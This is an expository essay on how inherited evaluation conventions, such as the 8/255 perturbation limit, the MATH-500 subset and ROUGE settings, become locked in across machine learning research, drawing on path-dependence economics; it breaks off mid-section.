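# How inherited evaluation conventions lock in across machine learning and AI safety research

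## What is an evaluation convention, and when is it locked in?

A choice about how to test a machine learning system is an evaluation convention when researchers make it because earlier researchers did. It may be a numerical cut-off, the wording of a prompt, the number of attempts a system gets, or a few hundred test questions that stand in for a larger set. Most of these choices are small, and papers often describe them in only a line or two, but the scores that depend on them influence which methods get published and funded. AI developers also cite these scores when they argue that a new model is safe to release.

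Shared tests became the norm for institutional reasons. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces them to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted a way to tell whether the AI research it funded was making progress. It moved researchers towards concrete problems with public data and tested their programs on data the programs had not seen. This practice gave rise to the modern benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. In MNIST, a famous early benchmark, the items are small images of handwritten digits, and the score is the share that a program identifies correctly. Researchers now usually justify a new method by showing that it beats the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark.

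A convention is locked in when it persists because switching is difficult, even though researchers know of a better alternative they could use. The idea comes from economics, where people have long disagreed about how often lock-in happens.

### One model, two scores

Two teams test a hypothetical language model, Heron, on a benchmark of 1,000 science questions with four answer options each. The first team's prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every question, puts five solved questions before each new one. Software checks which of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability, and Heron gets 720 questions right. The second team leaves out the solved questions and lets Heron write freely. A script searches the text for the word "Answer" followed by a letter and counts everything else as wrong. Heron's answer is again correct on 720 questions, but the script misses 80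 of these because Heron phrases the answer differently.

One paper reports 72% and the other 64%. Both teams used the same metric, accuracy (the share of questions the model gets right), but their evaluation protocols differed. An evaluation protocol is everything that turns a system and a benchmark into a score, including the items, the prompt, the number of attempts, the metric and the software. It may also include a threshold, a cut-off that turns a number into a verdict. If the field treats 70% as a pass, Heron passes in one paper and fails in the other.

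Suppose Heron is compared with a baseline, meaning an earlier method whose score a new one has to beat. This baseline, Wren, has a published score of 68% from the first protocol. If the second team compared its own 64% for Heron with that figure, it would conclude that Heron is worse than Wren. Checking this requires running Wren under the second protocol. If Wren then scores 60%, Heron still leads and only the scores have changed. If Wren scores 66%, because it happens to phrase its answers the way the script expects, there is a ranking reversal, meaning that the order of the two models depends on the protocol.

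In Freiesleben and Zezulka's general formulation, measurements M(F) on a set of models F support an inference I only together with some assumptions A, or M(F) ∧ A → I. One such assumption is that the scores being compared came from the same protocol, which is easy to assume without noticing when a results table draws on a dozen papers. A benchmark's name does not fully specify the protocol. *OLMES* (2024), a proposal for a common standard, gives the example of "25-shot ARC Challenge", which names a set of science questions and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The phrase leaves enough of the setup open that different papers report different scores under it, usually without giving reasons for their setups.

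### Why authors copy

Copying an existing protocol is usually sensible for an author, largely because it saves money. If Heron's developers use Wren's protocol, they can take Wren's score from the earlier paper and pay only for their own run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, yet the cost of running benchmarks has stayed level or risen because newer models are larger and write out longer reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, a run costs thousands of dollars for some models, and a study that compares many models needs many runs.

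Reviewers also know roughly what a good score looks like in a familiar setup, and they do not have to ask why a paper does not use the usual test.

Less obviously, a convention also helps keep researchers honest. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) summarises work by Dehghani and colleagues on research communities with no agreed benchmark, where researchers have an incentive to choose the datasets and metrics that suit their own model. Dehghani and colleagues call this rigging. Without a convention, Heron's developers could run both protocols, publish the 72% and never mention the 64%. A convention that predates Heron takes that option away, whether or not anyone had a good reason for choosing it.

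### Increasing returns

The standard account of how such a rule becomes locked in begins with the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. Better engineering had removed that reason by the mid-1890s, just as the American industry was settling on his layout. David names three causes. First, keyboards and typists' skills had to match, which he calls technical interrelatedness. Second, the whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it. Third, retraining typists was expensive, while manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, so they built machines to suit the typists.

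All three have counterparts in evaluation. A new score can be usefully compared only with old scores from the same protocol. Each paper that reports under a protocol adds another score for later papers to use. The money and labour spent on earlier runs can't be recovered, and if a developer has withdrawn an old model, nobody can repeat its run.

W. Brian Arthur modeled lock-in mathematically. His working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where cars arrive and no driver cares which side of the road to use. Once one side gets ahead by chance, everyone adopts it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) treats the harder case in which people have preferences. Suppose a newcomer would get *a* from technology A and *b* from technology B if nobody else used either, with *b* larger than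 *a*, and suppose each earlier adopter of a technology adds *s* to its value. The newcomer still picks A once A's lead in adopters exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. Puffert's encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, reproduces a numerical version in which *a* is 8, *b* is 10 and every ten adopters add 1, so a lead of more than 20 adopters outweighs the preference for B. If earlier adopters also add value for those who prefer A, they choose A as well, and its lead can only grow.

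That outcome need not be bad, since some people preferred A all along. The outcome in Arthur's second example is worse. Everyone now has the same payoffs. A gives 10 to the earliest adopters, rising to 19 after ninety adoptions, while B starts at 4 and rises to 31. Each newcomer compares the current payoffs and chooses A, so nobody adopts B. If the payoffs rise in steps of ten adopters, a hundred people get a total of 1,450 from A, when they would have got 1,750 from B.

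### A dozen baselines

A better test protocol can lose in the same way. Suppose researchers find a fault in a benchmark's usual protocol and someone designs a better one. The new protocol uses a different prompt, so every model has to be run again. Twelve earlier models have published scores under the old protocol and none under the new. A run costs $500, and each author would pay $1,000 for the more trustworthy result. These figures are invented, though $500 is low compared with the costs in *The Price of Progress*.

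| | Old protocol | New protocol, first user | New protocol, later users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the author must pay for | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Cost | $500 | $6,500 | $500 |
| Value of the better test to the author | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Net result | −$500 | −$5,500 | +$500 |

Switching to the better test would cost the first author an extra $6,000 for a gain of $1,000, so the author sensibly keeps the old protocol. That paper becomes the thirteenth baseline under the old protocol, which makes switching slightly more expensive for the next author. But if twenty such papers are coming, the better test is worth $20,000 to their authors together, and the $6,000 has to be spent only once, so the field would be ahead from the seventh paper on.

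This situation is a Nash equilibrium: no author gains by switching conventions alone, so the convention persists even though nobody is lazy or confused. It is also wasteful, because $300 from each of the twenty authors would pay for the reruns and leave all of them better off, but someone would have to collect the money.

### Why persistence proves little

The main objection to lock-in stories is that this sort of waste is much easier to assert than to demonstrate. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three situations that such stories often conflate. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as can happen when two options were equally good. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than an alternative that nobody could have recognised as better at the time, which is regrettable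 but not a mistake. Third-degree path dependence is the only kind that involves an error someone could have remedied, because people knew of a better and feasible alternative and failed to take it.

A switch is feasible only if its benefit exceeds its full cost, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. In the example above, if only five more papers were coming, the new protocol would bring $5,000 of benefit for $6,000 of reruns, so the field would be right to keep the worse test.

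They also doubt that remediable errors last, because whoever knows of a better option can usually profit from it. The owner of technology B in Arthur's table could subsidise the first adopters and recover the money later. Their main case is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had about a two-year lead in the American market, but VHS overtook it within months of launching there because its tapes ran longer. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis also showed in 1990 that the evidence for a dramatically better typewriter keyboard came from dubious experiments. In the ergonomic studies they cited, the advantage was only 2 to 6%, and their claim that switching would not be worthwhile appears to hold.

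David defended path dependence by replying that one has to compare whole histories, including ones that never happened, rather than end states. Puffert, another defender, objects that the original examples mostly involved poor foresight and were never meant as cases of remediable error. He also offers a case that comes close to remediable error. British railways kept small, antiquated coal wagons until the nationalisations after the Second World War, although one historian estimates that replacing them would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Ownership of the wagons was scattered, and a railway saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone. Puffert does not decide whether this was a remediable error, because the estimate leaves out the cost of changing the institutions that kept ownership scattered.

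Evaluation protocols seem more like the coal wagons than the video recorders. Nobody can normally charge later authors for using a prompt template, so technology B has no obvious sponsor to subsidize its adoption. A funder or a benchmark's maintainers might pay for the reruns, if only for reputation, but they cannot recover the cost from users as Sony or JVC could. The optimism of Liebowitz and Margolis therefore only partly applies here. Anyone who calls a convention locked in must still meet their full burden of proof by naming the better alternative, showing that researchers knew of it, and counting the cost of the change.

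### Path dependence in machine learning

Freiesleben and Zezulka remark that philosophers of science have paid little attention to benchmarks, but a few writers have applied path dependence to machine learning. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) applies it to model architectures. It argues that the software, skills and published findings built up around neural networks make any other approach harder to try, and that the route to this point was partly arbitrary. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li extend the argument to benchmarks. They argue that a test that favours one kind of model draws investment towards that kind, which then does even better on similar tests. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) makes a much broader claim about all of science and supports it with analogy and chosen examples, so it is harder to assess.

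The argument about architectures does not fully answer the 1995 objection. As Fishman and Hancox-Li acknowledge, the only way to learn whether a neglected approach would have done better is to invest as much time and energy in it as the dominant one received, and hardly anyone will do that. Protocols are easier to investigate because a researcher can often rescore stored answers under a different rule, or rerun a model with a different prompt, and see what changes. Claims of lock-in are therefore more testable for evaluation conventions than for most of the things economists and philosophers have applied the idea to.

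### Four tests

The theory and the objection to it together suggest four questions to put to any particular convention:

1. Was the original choice arbitrary?
2. Did later authors copy it without a fresh justification?
3. Did it persist after researchers knew of a better option that they could afford to use?
4. Did it change anyone's conclusions?

A choice is arbitrary in this sense if other values would have served as well and its originator gave no reason tied to what the test was supposed to measure. Calling a choice arbitrary is not in itself a criticism, since which side of the road a country drives on is arbitrary too. One team's choice becomes a convention when others copy it. But a group that checks an old threshold against its own data and keeps it has made a new decision, even if the number is the same. An arbitrary, widely copied convention can still be harmless if nothing better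 was available or if the drawbacks of switching would have outweighed the benefits.

An evaluation convention is locked in when researchers keep using it despite a better option. This persistence is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires dates and the effort or expense of switching, as well as a list of papers that used the old method.

A locked-in protocol may shift every score by a similar amount without changing the order of the systems, and rankings often do stay the same when the protocol changes. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) measured how often they reverse for methods that infer which genes control which others. Changing one element of the protocol reversed between 16% and 32% of the rankings, depending on the element, compared with about 50% expected from a random ordering. Most comparisons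 therefore held, but reversals were common enough that a claim based on one protocol needs checking.

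## How does one paper's choice become everyone's default?

Researchers often repeat an earlier protocol choice for reasons that have little to do with the choice itself. They may want to reuse an old score or to justify a setting quickly with a citation. Sometimes the software they download uses that setting by default, and sometimes they expect reviewers to ask for the usual test. The evidence for these four reasons is uneven. Several teams have counted which datasets and baselines papers reuse, but the evidence about reviewers is mostly anecdotal.

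### Reused baselines

Copying a baseline score ties a new paper to the old protocol, as in the example of the twelve baselines. In *AgentExpt*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how heavily papers rely on older methods. They used software to extract the baselines and datasets from the experiment sections of 108,825 papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences between 2015 and 2025. This produced 543,205 links between papers and baselines, or about five per paper. In recent years, more than 70% of the baselines in use dated from an earlier year, and in some periods more than 85% did.

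Those high percentages are close to guaranteed, because a baseline is by definition an earlier method, and even a method published the previous December counts as reused. The data also do not separate authors who reran the baseline from authors who copied its score, and only copying the score ties an author to the old protocol. *AgentExpt* therefore shows that papers depend on earlier methods, but how often this dependence determines the protocol still has to be inferred.

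Li and colleagues collected data to train a system that recommends baselines and datasets for a new research idea. They say researchers already choose baselines and datasets by looking at what a few closely related papers used. The system does much the same thing, and a recommendation counts as correct if it matches what a real paper used. A tool graded this way learns a field's habits whether or not they are good ones. If many researchers came to rely on such tools, conventions would probably spread faster.

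### A citation in place of a reason

Papers have little room to explain settings, and a citation takes half a line. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu et al., 2026) compares methods for detecting when a language model's reasoning has gone wrong. Its main metric is AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. The paper introduces AUC with the words "Following prior work" and two citations.

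AUC may well be the right metric, and these authors are careful. Their paper is meant to test whether detectors examine the reasoning or only the final answer. A citation like this usefully shows that the new scores use the same metric as the cited ones. But it also suggests that someone has already established that the metric suits the purpose, and readers can confirm that only by opening the cited papers, which may in turn cite others.

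### Code and leaderboards

Ready-to-run code spreads a protocol more faithfully than a written description does, because it includes the details nobody thought to describe. It also makes copying the easiest option. A researcher who downloads an evaluation script gets its prompt, metric and threshold without deciding on any of them.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for signs that working code helps a benchmark spread. They studied all 31 benchmarks they could find that were published between November 2022 and November 2024 on three safety problems of language models: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and hallucination (false statements presented as fact). They collected 382 other papers on the same subjects as a control group. Two doctoral researchers separately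 tried to run the code of every benchmark that had published any, with a limit of four hours each. Only 39% of the 31 benchmarks had code that ran as supplied, and another 29% had code that ran after repairs.

No central record shows who uses which benchmark, so Chu and colleagues measured adoption by citations per day, excluding self-citations. Benchmarks with runnable code drew significantly more citations than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004), but benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not. Adoption also correlated with author prominence, measured by the highest h-index on the author list (rank correlation 0.71). The h-index reflects how often a researcher's papers are cited. Standard measures of code quality, such as the score from the automatic checker Pylint, did not correlate significantly with adoption.

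This fits the idea that researchers adopt what works straight away and comes from people they have heard of, though the study can't show that either factor causes adoption. Prominent authors may build better benchmarks, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, and researchers may cite a benchmark without running it. The finding on code quality is the weakest of the three. With only 27 public repositories, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for testing many factors at once, so the study could have missed a moderate preference for well-written code.

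Broken code causes a different problem, because researchers who repair it keep the benchmark's name but no longer follow its exact protocol. Six of the 27 repositories used OpenAI's software library in a way that failed after the library's interface changed. One of the two researchers rewrote the calls to the library, while the other wrote wrappers around them or patched the library itself. Both got the code to run, but it was no longer exactly what the benchmark's makers had written. Two papers using these different repairs would both report results on the same benchmark. The next section considers whether such scores are comparable.

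### What reviewers expect

Many researchers believe that reviewers ask for the familiar test, but there is little direct evidence. The clearest statement comes from Bernard Koch, a sociologist who studies how machine learning researchers use datasets. In an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch describes an author who knows of a dataset better suited to the problem but still has to "use something that's widely recognized" to give the paper legitimacy. Koch offers this as one likely explanation for a pattern in the data and did not measure it.

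Several large conferences publish their reviews, so a researcher could measure reviewers' influence by counting how often they ask for a particular benchmark or setting and checking whether the authors then add it. The count would miss authors who add the usual test in advance to avoid the request.

### The 8/255 limit

Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers in adversarial robustness build these attacks and defences against them, and must decide how large a change the attacker may make. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The usual limit for small images is a change of 8 up or down to each number, about 3% of the range.

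The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image, and ε is 8/255 when those numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every permitted δ. Computing this exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers run strong attacks and report the model's accuracy under them, which can overstate the true figure but never understate it.

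Robust accuracy depends heavily on ε, the limit on how far an attacker may shift each pixel value. When ε is zero, robust accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. When ε is more than half the range of pixel values, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can tell what it originally showed. Any useful limit lies somewhere in between.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did much to make 8 the standard value with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They made classifiers more robust by training them on attacked images. Their main test on colour photographs used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, with ε set to 8 in both training and testing. Their network correctly classified 87.3% of the ordinary test images, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

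Mądry and colleagues explained why they chose this type of limit. The permitted changes should capture "perceptual similarity between images", and earlier work had treated a cap on the change to each number as a natural way to do this. They did not explain in the main text why the cap is 8 instead of 6 or 10. They did not treat the value as settled, and they also plotted their networks' accuracy at other values of ε and called for fuller notions of similarity.

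Mądry's group also released its networks and invited other researchers to attack them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) wrote in *RobustBench* that it had become common practice to test new attacks on the public models from Mądry's group and one other. This is an example of the baseline route. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network was trained to withstand changes of up to 8, so 8 was the natural size to use when attacking it and comparing the result with earlier attacks. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have been overfitted to these few networks.

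*RobustBench* turned the habit into a formal standard. It is a public leaderboard that runs the same set of strong attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. The field needed a common test because many published defences had looked strong only against weak attacks. Croce and colleagues set the size of the perturbation using "thresholds ε established in the literature", which they describe as small enough that an image's true label should stay the same. They fixed 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class relative, CIFAR-100. The leaderboard soon held more than 120 evaluations, and researchers could download more than 80 of the models. The paper's sample code evaluates a new model in one line that specifies the dataset and the type of perturbation, so the user never has to enter 8/255.

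*VanillaBench* (2026) calls *RobustBench* the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Papers written after it tend to justify the number by pointing to its popularity:

- Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, say that their limits "were chosen based on threat models used in previous works", and name *RobustBench*.
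- A student thesis, *Btech thesis report on adversarial attack detection and purification* (2022), gives 8/255 as the value "most commonly chosen" for CIFAR-10 and cites three papers.
- *SORA* (2026), which proposes a cheaper way to train robust models, uses the value on five of its six datasets, "similar to all previous works".

Valentim and colleagues therefore rely on *RobustBench*, which relies on the literature. The main text of one of the best-known papers in that literature gives no reason for the number.

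Some authors do reconsider the perturbation limit, usually after looking at the images. *SORA* lowers it to 3/255 for its sixth dataset, grey-scale images of kidney cells, so that the changes stay invisible and do not accidentally alter the true label. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) scores defences over a range of perturbation sizes, so it needed an upper limit. On the 0–255 scale, it uses 16, beyond which a person begins to see the change, and 30, beyond which a person can no longer tell what the image shows.

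The usual defence of 8/255 is that it leaves an image's true label intact. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this by showing people attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, and that people would score only about 90% on the test. The human study was small, so the figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, nobody could reach a perfect score, and the paper's best model, at 74%, is about 16 points below human performance.

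Mądry's group probably could not have seen this in 2017, because robust networks were much weaker then. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks confuse people more when the network under attack is robust, so a limit that was safe for the first models may have become unsafe as the models improved.

The 8/255 limit has some features of a locked-in convention. Authors have copied it, the exact value was arbitrary within some range, and switching would take a lot of work. *RobustBench* deliberately tests models under the kind of attack they were trained to resist, so a new limit would require new training as well as new tests. But there is no better option that people could adopt today. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only images that still fit their labels, but this is still a research goal. A smaller ε would be easier to adopt and might produce fewer mislabelled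 images, but someone would have to show that it gives a better test. Meanwhile, the shared limit has made more than a hundred defences comparable.

### MATH-500

The second choice was to test on only 500 problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 mathematics competition problems with 5,000 reserved for testing. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to check solutions one step at a time. They worried that it would overfit to the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and kept the other 500, picked at random, for testing. Later papers call these problems MATH-500.

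Unlike the 8/255 limit, this choice had a reason. Lightman and colleagues could not fairly test on problems they had trained on, and a random draw gave them a representative sample of the whole test set. They also released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps. Anyone who trains on all of its training problems faces the same restriction, because those problems include 4,500 from the original test set.

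Other authors have inherited the subset without that reason. Zollicoffer and colleagues' proposed detector uses fixed weights and needs no training on MATH problems, so they did not need to set aside the 4,500 problems. They cite Lightman and colleagues for MATH-500, which they describe as covering "competition-level mathematics across seven subject areas". That is a reason to use MATH, but it applies equally to the full test set.

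They could have given good reasons for using only 500 problems. Sampling ten solutions per problem from each of five models produces 25,000 solutions on those problems, and would produce 250,000 on the full test set. Also, because PRM800K is public, developers may have trained the models on the other 4,500 problems, which would make the small set the cleaner test.

MATH-500 measures accuracy less precisely than the full 5,000-problem test set. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points on 500 problems, compared with about 0.8 on 5,000. A one-point lead on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, although comparing two models on the same questions can be somewhat more precise than these margins suggest.

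Later papers can shrink an inherited subset further. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses 150 of the 500 test questions, "due to computational constraints". It analyzes individual solution steps, and the 150 questions provide 1,152 steps, of which only 129 contain an error for the method to find. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) also tests on 500 MATH problems, but it uses 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Papers that test refusal reuse an even smaller subset of 50 harmful requests, which a later section discusses.

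On the present evidence, the convention of using MATH-500 began for a sound reason but has a known drawback. Researchers who need to distinguish between two models that perform similarly can go back to the full test set if they can afford the runs and have grounds to think the models have not trained on it. The only pressure to keep using the smaller set is that most of the scores they want to compare with come from it.

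### What the counts of datasets show

Datasets are much easier to follow than thresholds or subsets because they have names and authors usually cite them. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used Papers With Code, an online catalogue that linked machine learning papers to datasets and tasks. Their main analysis covers 49,008 dataset uses and 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis.

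They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has *n* datasets and papers use dataset *i* a total of *xᵢ* times, with mean *x̄*, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiply this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median task in 2020 scored 0.60. A task with four datasets and 100 uses would score 0.60 if one dataset had 70 uses and the other three had 10 each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The change was smaller in language processing, and whether it was a rise or a fall depended on the statistical model.

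Papers also often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. In half of the tasks, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 57.8% of use. The corresponding figure was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing. In most tasks, most of the distinct datasets had been created for that task, but papers used them less. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers tested on a dataset designed for that task. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

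Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DataFinder*, found a similar pattern by another method. They tagged 17,495 AI papers with the datasets each one used, counting a dataset as used if the paper cited its source and mentioned it at least twice in the relevant sections. In every field they examined, more than half of the papers used at least one of the five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI. But the average dataset was only about five years old when a paper used it, so a field can concentrate on a few datasets without keeping the same ones for decades.

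Concentration also has legitimate causes. Koch and colleagues point out that a community needs to work on a benchmark for some time to learn whether it is good, and that only a few institutions have access to some data, such as medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. In the AIhub interview, Koch stresses that the study measures exposure to risks such as overfitting and does not show that they have occurred.

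### Tracing a choice to its source

None of these studies tracks protocol choices. Koch and colleagues count datasets, *AgentExpt* counts datasets and baselines, and *Benchmark of Benchmarks* treats each benchmark as a unit. A database of this kind doesn't distinguish between papers that test on 5,000, 500 or 150 MATH problems.

A study from biomedicine offers a model for examining this question more closely. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg published *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* in the *BMJ*. It examines the claim that, in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, patients' muscles produce β-amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim, mapped the 675 citations between them that bore on it, and recorded whether each citation supported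 the claim or cast doubt on it.

The map showed how the claim had gained authority. Authors rarely cited the papers whose data weakened it. Reviews and other papers with no data of their own repeated it, which made it seem better supported. Some hypotheses became accepted as fact only because later papers cited them as fact. An ordinary citation count would have shown none of this, because it doesn't record why one paper cites another.

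A similar study of 8/255 would start with every paper that reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each paper, it would record the value of ε and how that value is justified, which might be by an experiment, an argument, a citation or nothing. It would then follow only the citations given for ε and count how many of these citation chains end in evidence. This would take a lot of reading, but *AgentExpt* has shown that software can extract experimental details from more than 100,000 papers. The results could also show whether authors who cite *RobustBench* know of the doubts that Bartoldson and colleagues raised.

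Nobody appears to have published such a map for any protocol choice in machine learning. The phrases quoted above show that some authors justify 8/255 by precedent alone, but a few examples cannot show how common this is. A citation map would also miss authors who run the *RobustBench* code without mentioning ε, because the limit then appears only in the software. A complete study would have to trace which code each paper used as well as which papers it cites.

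## Can two scores with the same name be compared?

Many papers omit the details a reader would need to check whether two scores with the same name came from the same protocol. The best evidence concerns ROUGE, a metric for automatic summaries, because one researcher checked how it was computed in thousands of papers. Language model benchmarks have the same problem, and the differences can be much larger.

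### ROUGE on two short sentences

ROUGE measures how many words a program's summary shares with a reference summary that a person wrote. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in 2004, and Lin's script, ROUGE-1.5.5, is the standard version.

Suppose the reference is "heavy rain closed the coastal road" and the program writes "rain closes the road". Three of the program's four words also occur in the reference, so precision is 3/4. Those three words are half of the reference's six, so recall is 3/6. ROUGE-1, the variant that counts single words, usually combines the two in an F1 score:

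F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.60

Papers multiply this by 100, so they would report 60. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts.

The score depends on a few settings. Stemming cuts words to their stem, so "closes" matches "closed". Another setting discards common words such as "the" before counting. Some authors may also report recall where others report F1.

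| Setting | Shared words | Precision | Recall | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | 3/4 | 3/6 | 60 |
| With stemming | 4 | 4/4 | 4/6 | 80 |
| Without common words | 2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 50 |
| Recall only | 3 | 3/4 | 3/6 | 50 |

All four are ROUGE-1 scores for the same pair of sentences. Averaging over the thousands of texts in a real test set makes the effects smaller. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) measured them on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, using a baseline called Lead-3 that copies the first three sentences of each article. Stemming raised its ROUGE-1 score by 1.68 points, and discarding common words lowered it by 2.21. Removing the breaks between sentences, which affects only ROUGE-L, lowered that score by 11.17 points. The five leading models on this dataset differed by an average of only 0.50 points on ROUGE-1 and 0.53 on ROUGE-L.

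### What 2,834 papers disclosed

Grusky searched the full text of 100,582 machine learning papers and found 2,834 that computed ROUGE scores. Text-matching rules extracted each paper's description of its software and settings, and a human reviewer corrected the results. The review also covered 831 code repositories from these papers.

Only 5% of the papers listed their settings. A third released some code, but only 12% released code with a usable ROUGE evaluation, and 35% cited a ROUGE software package. Overall, 20% met a fairly lenient standard for reproducibility, which required a paper to name its software and settings, name software that has no settings, or release complete evaluation code. Grusky compares this 20% with the 39% of psychology studies that replicated in a well-known project, but the psychologists repeated the experiments, whereas Grusky checked only whether a paper gave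 enough information for someone to try.

Packages that compute some scores incorrectly received 76% of the software citations. Grusky tested all 17 unofficial packages with at least two citations in the collection. Each package scored the same Lead-3 summaries of about 13,000 articles, and Grusky compared each score with the one from ROUGE-1.5.5. A package passed only if every individual score and the overall average matched. One package passed, and its distributor also supplied a faulty package under the same name.

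Some faults were much more serious than others. One package split texts into letters instead of words and got every score wrong. Another always applied stemming, so its scores were all correct when the user wanted stemming, but 46% of its ROUGE-1 scores were wrong when the user didn't. Google's package was correct for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 without stemming, but by default it computed ROUGE-L differently from the original script.

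The 76% is not the share of papers with wrong scores, since some authors will have used a faulty package in a way that avoids the fault. The share could also differ among the many papers that cite no software. Grusky estimates that more than 2,000 papers used a faulty package. This assumes that authors who don't name their software choose faulty packages as often as those who do, which nobody can check from the papers alone.

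Some of the resulting errors would be easy to spot. When Grusky scored Lead-3 with the package that splits texts into letters, its ROUGE-1 score rose from 40.34 to 73.89, far above the 47.78 of the best published model in the comparison. Smaller errors are probably more harmful, because the scores still look plausible. The summarisation models BART and PEGASUS have nearly identical published ROUGE-1 scores, 44.16 and 44.17, but the PEGASUS score appears to include stemming and the BART score does not. If stemming raised BART's score about as much as it raised Lead-3's, BART would be more than a point ahead.

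Even naming the package may not be enough to make two scores comparable. BART appears to have used files2rouge when it did not apply stemming by default. The package's developer turned stemming on by default in August 2020, so anyone who reruns BART with the current version of files2rouge and its default settings will get different scores.

Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) built *CiteBench*, a benchmark for programs that write the passages in which one scientific paper cites others. They first computed ROUGE scores with a package from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and models. When they switched to files2rouge, which an earlier team had used, their ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores rose by about 3 points, mainly because of stemming. On that earlier team's dataset, their best model beats a baseline that copies the first three sentences of its input by 3.2 ROUGE-L points.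 Comparing scores from different packages could therefore make copying look about as good as the best model.

### BLEU and its successors

Machine translation researchers had already received a similar warning. Their main metric, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a program's translation shares with a human one. The count depends on how the software splits the human translation into words, for example whether "rich-text" is one word or two. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations under several common schemes and found gaps of about one point on average and up to 1.8. Post could not determine which scheme was used in four of seven influential papers, including the one that introduced the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based.

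To solve this, Post built a shared tool, SacreBLEU, which downloads the human translations itself, splits them in a fixed way and prints a line recording every setting. Post modeled this on research on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, where a standard script had kept scores comparable for almost thirty years. Some of the choices in that script were debatable, such as whether to count punctuation, but everyone used the same ones.

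The same problem affects newer metrics that use a language model called BERT to compare meanings instead of matching words. In *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) tried to reproduce published results for four such metrics and had trouble with three. The causes included undocumented text processing and missing code. One team had checked its metric against the wrong column of a data file instead of the human ratings, which inflated the result by 5 points.

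### One question, two ways to score it

Evaluation software often marks multiple-choice questions by the probabilities a model assigns to the answers, as Heron's first team did. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) shows that the two common ways of doing this can give very different scores on ARC Challenge, the set of science questions mentioned earlier.

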